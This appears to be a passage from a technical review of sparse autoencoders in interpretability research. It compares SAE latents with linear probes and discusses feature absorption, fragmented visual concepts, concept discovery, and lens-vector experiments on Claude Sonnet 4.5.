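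In March 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result for a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. An ordinary linear probe did better than SAE latents, especially on kinds of requests absent from its training data. The team decided to deprioritize SAE research. Wu and colleagues (2025) compared methods for detecting concepts and for steering a model's output, and found SAEs uncompetitive at both.

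The comparison between probes and SAEs is uneven because probes are trained with labels that SAEs don't use. It also tests whether SAE latents are useful more than whether they identify the network's features. "Harmful intent" may be a combination of many features, in which case no single latent should match it. But several latents together could still represent the combination, so the consistent advantage of ordinary probes suggests that SAEs lose relevant information or represent it less accurately.

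Absorption is one reason that latents fail to respond to inputs they should detect. In Gemma 2 2B, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found a latent that responds to words beginning with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but is inactive on the word "short". A second latent, specific to that word, has absorbed the information. Switching off this second latent sharply reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter, and no other latent had a comparable effect. Relying on the S latent would therefore miss "short", even though the model encodes the word's first letter and a linear probe can read it.

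Better estimates of the latent values may help with editing more than with detection. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) tests an SAE that can revise its estimates up to 40 times, again on Gemma 2 2B. Accuracy at detecting named concepts from a few latents peaked within the first few revisions, but the editing score generally kept improving. A one-pass encoder is therefore unlikely to be the main reason that latents detect concepts less accurately than probes.

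### Fragments of visual concepts

SAEs also split concepts in vision models that divide an image into small patches and compute an activation for each. In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) studied one such model, DINOv2, which is trained without labels. They found that different latents responded to neighbouring patches of the same object, and that the latent for an object was often inactive on some patches where it should have been active.

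They trace this to the training loss, which adds up the errors and penalties of the patches separately. Shuffling the patches of an image therefore leaves the loss unchanged, and an explanation that uses one latent for a whole lawn has no advantage over one that switches latents from patch to patch. But a patch's neighbours predict its activation better than other patches from the same image do.

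An alternative sparse autoencoder (SAE) design splits each image patch's latents into two groups, encouraging one to agree with neighbouring patches and leaving local details to the other. It was evaluated by taking the latent that best detected each labelled kind of object or surface and dividing its F1 score by that of a linear probe. For TopK SAEs, the average ratio rose from 57.5% to 65.4%. The new SAEs generally reconstructed the activations less accurately, mostly in the fine detail.

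The improvement is partly expected, because people label images in connected regions and the new loss rewards them. However, the result shows that assumptions about the data can bring latents closer to human concepts even when reconstruction gets worse. A single latent still performs much worse than a linear probe.

### Discovering concepts instead of detecting them

Peng and colleagues (2025) reply to these negative results in the title of their paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. Anyone who can name a concept and collect labelled examples can train a probe for it, whereas an SAE is useful when nobody knows which concept to look for. For example, someone who wants to know why certain headlines attract more readers can search thousands of latents for the ones that predict readership, then work out what those latents respond to.

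In the chess dictionaries, one latent responds when a rook threatens a queen, wherever the two pieces are, and another responds to moves that answer a check by creating a pin. Karvonen and colleagues could describe these latents after seeing them, without training a probe for either property.

This is a good defence of SAEs as a tool. A researcher who discovers a concept this way can test it on new labelled examples, so the latent doesn't have to be accurate, and it doesn't matter much if other latents are meaningless. For the same reason, successful discoveries are weak evidence that the dictionary has the network's own directions. Some latents with random probe vectors were interpretable too, so a fair test would compare how many useful concepts people discover with a trained dictionary and with a random one.

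### A small component with a large effect

All these dictionaries learn by reconstructing activations, so training gives the most weight to whatever varies most, which may not be what matters most to the network. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 Anthropic study, gives an example in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The study first finds a vector for every token in the vocabulary. Let J be the average derivative of the model's final activations with respect to an activation h at an earlier layer, taken over many texts and over the current and later positions. If u is the token's unembedding vector, then

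v = Jᵀu

is the token's lens vector. The dot product of v with a small change in h estimates how much that change will raise the token's score, now or later in the text. There are more lens vectors than dimensions, so the researchers describe an activation by a sparse sum of them with nonnegative weights.

They then built vectors for whole concepts by recording the activation just before the model answered a request to talk about a concept and subtracting the average activation for 100 other concepts. The best combination of 16 lens vectors accounted for only 6–7% of a typical concept vector's variance.

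To compare the effects of the two parts, the researchers asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they replaced the item's vector with another item's, for example soccer's with rugby's. They counted how often the new item entered the model's five most likely answers.

| What the researchers exchanged | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The lens vectors themselves | 88% |
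| The part of the concept vector made of lens vectors | 59% |
| The rest of the concept vector | 5% |

The small part therefore had a much larger effect than the rest. When the researchers also stopped later layers from restoring the relevant lens values, the remaining 5% fell to zero.

Two details of the method make the result less surprising. The researchers scaled all the changes to the same length, which enlarged the small part almost fourfold relative to the rest. The lens vectors are also chosen for their effect on the model's output, which is what the experiment measures. To the extent that the linear estimate holds, a change along v raises the token's average score more than any other small change of the same length. The rest of the concept vector is nearly orthogonal to the lens vectors chosen to describe that vector, so by the same estimate it has almost no effect on their tokens.

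To address the difference in scale, the researchers ran another experiment in which they inserted a concept into the model's activations while it read a question, and later asked whether it had noticed an inserted thought. Inserting only the part of the concept's vector made of lens vectors led the model to name the concept almost as often as inserting the lens vectors themselves. Inserting the rest of the concept's vector seldom did, even at several times the strength.

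The other 93% is also useful, though the experiments measure only what the model can report. With the lens component suppressed, the model still wrote fluently and understood its input, but had trouble with more complex reasoning. It also used grammatical information that didn't appear in the lens. It supplied an adjective when the sentence it was continuing called for one, but the word "adjective" appeared among the lens readings only when the researchers asked about the part of speech.

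The absorbed letter S is a smaller example of the same effect. The latent for "short" had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe vector for words that begin with S, so about 1.4% of its squared length lay in that direction. When Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues removed that component, the latent no longer affected the model's choice of first letter.

A good SAE reconstruction can therefore omit what matters for a given behaviour. The part of an ordinary activation made of lens vectors never exceeded 10% of the variance, so an SAE could miss all of it and still explain 90%. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% unexplained, which could include all of this part. The Anthropic study doesn't measure whether SAEs miss it, and an SAE that explains less variance could preserve it better.

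Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can also use many latents to represent a direction that has little effect on the model's output. Braun and colleagues (2024) found that the direction with the most variance at one point in a model had no effect on the output after the first token. An SAE trained to reconstruct the model's activations used 593 latents to represent this direction, while one trained to preserve the model's output used two.

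Training on the output alone, however, may determine the directions even less than reconstruction does, because many different changes to an activation can leave the output the same. In experiments by Braun and colleagues, SAEs trained only on the output learned different latents from different random starts, while SAEs also trained to preserve the activations of later layers were stable.
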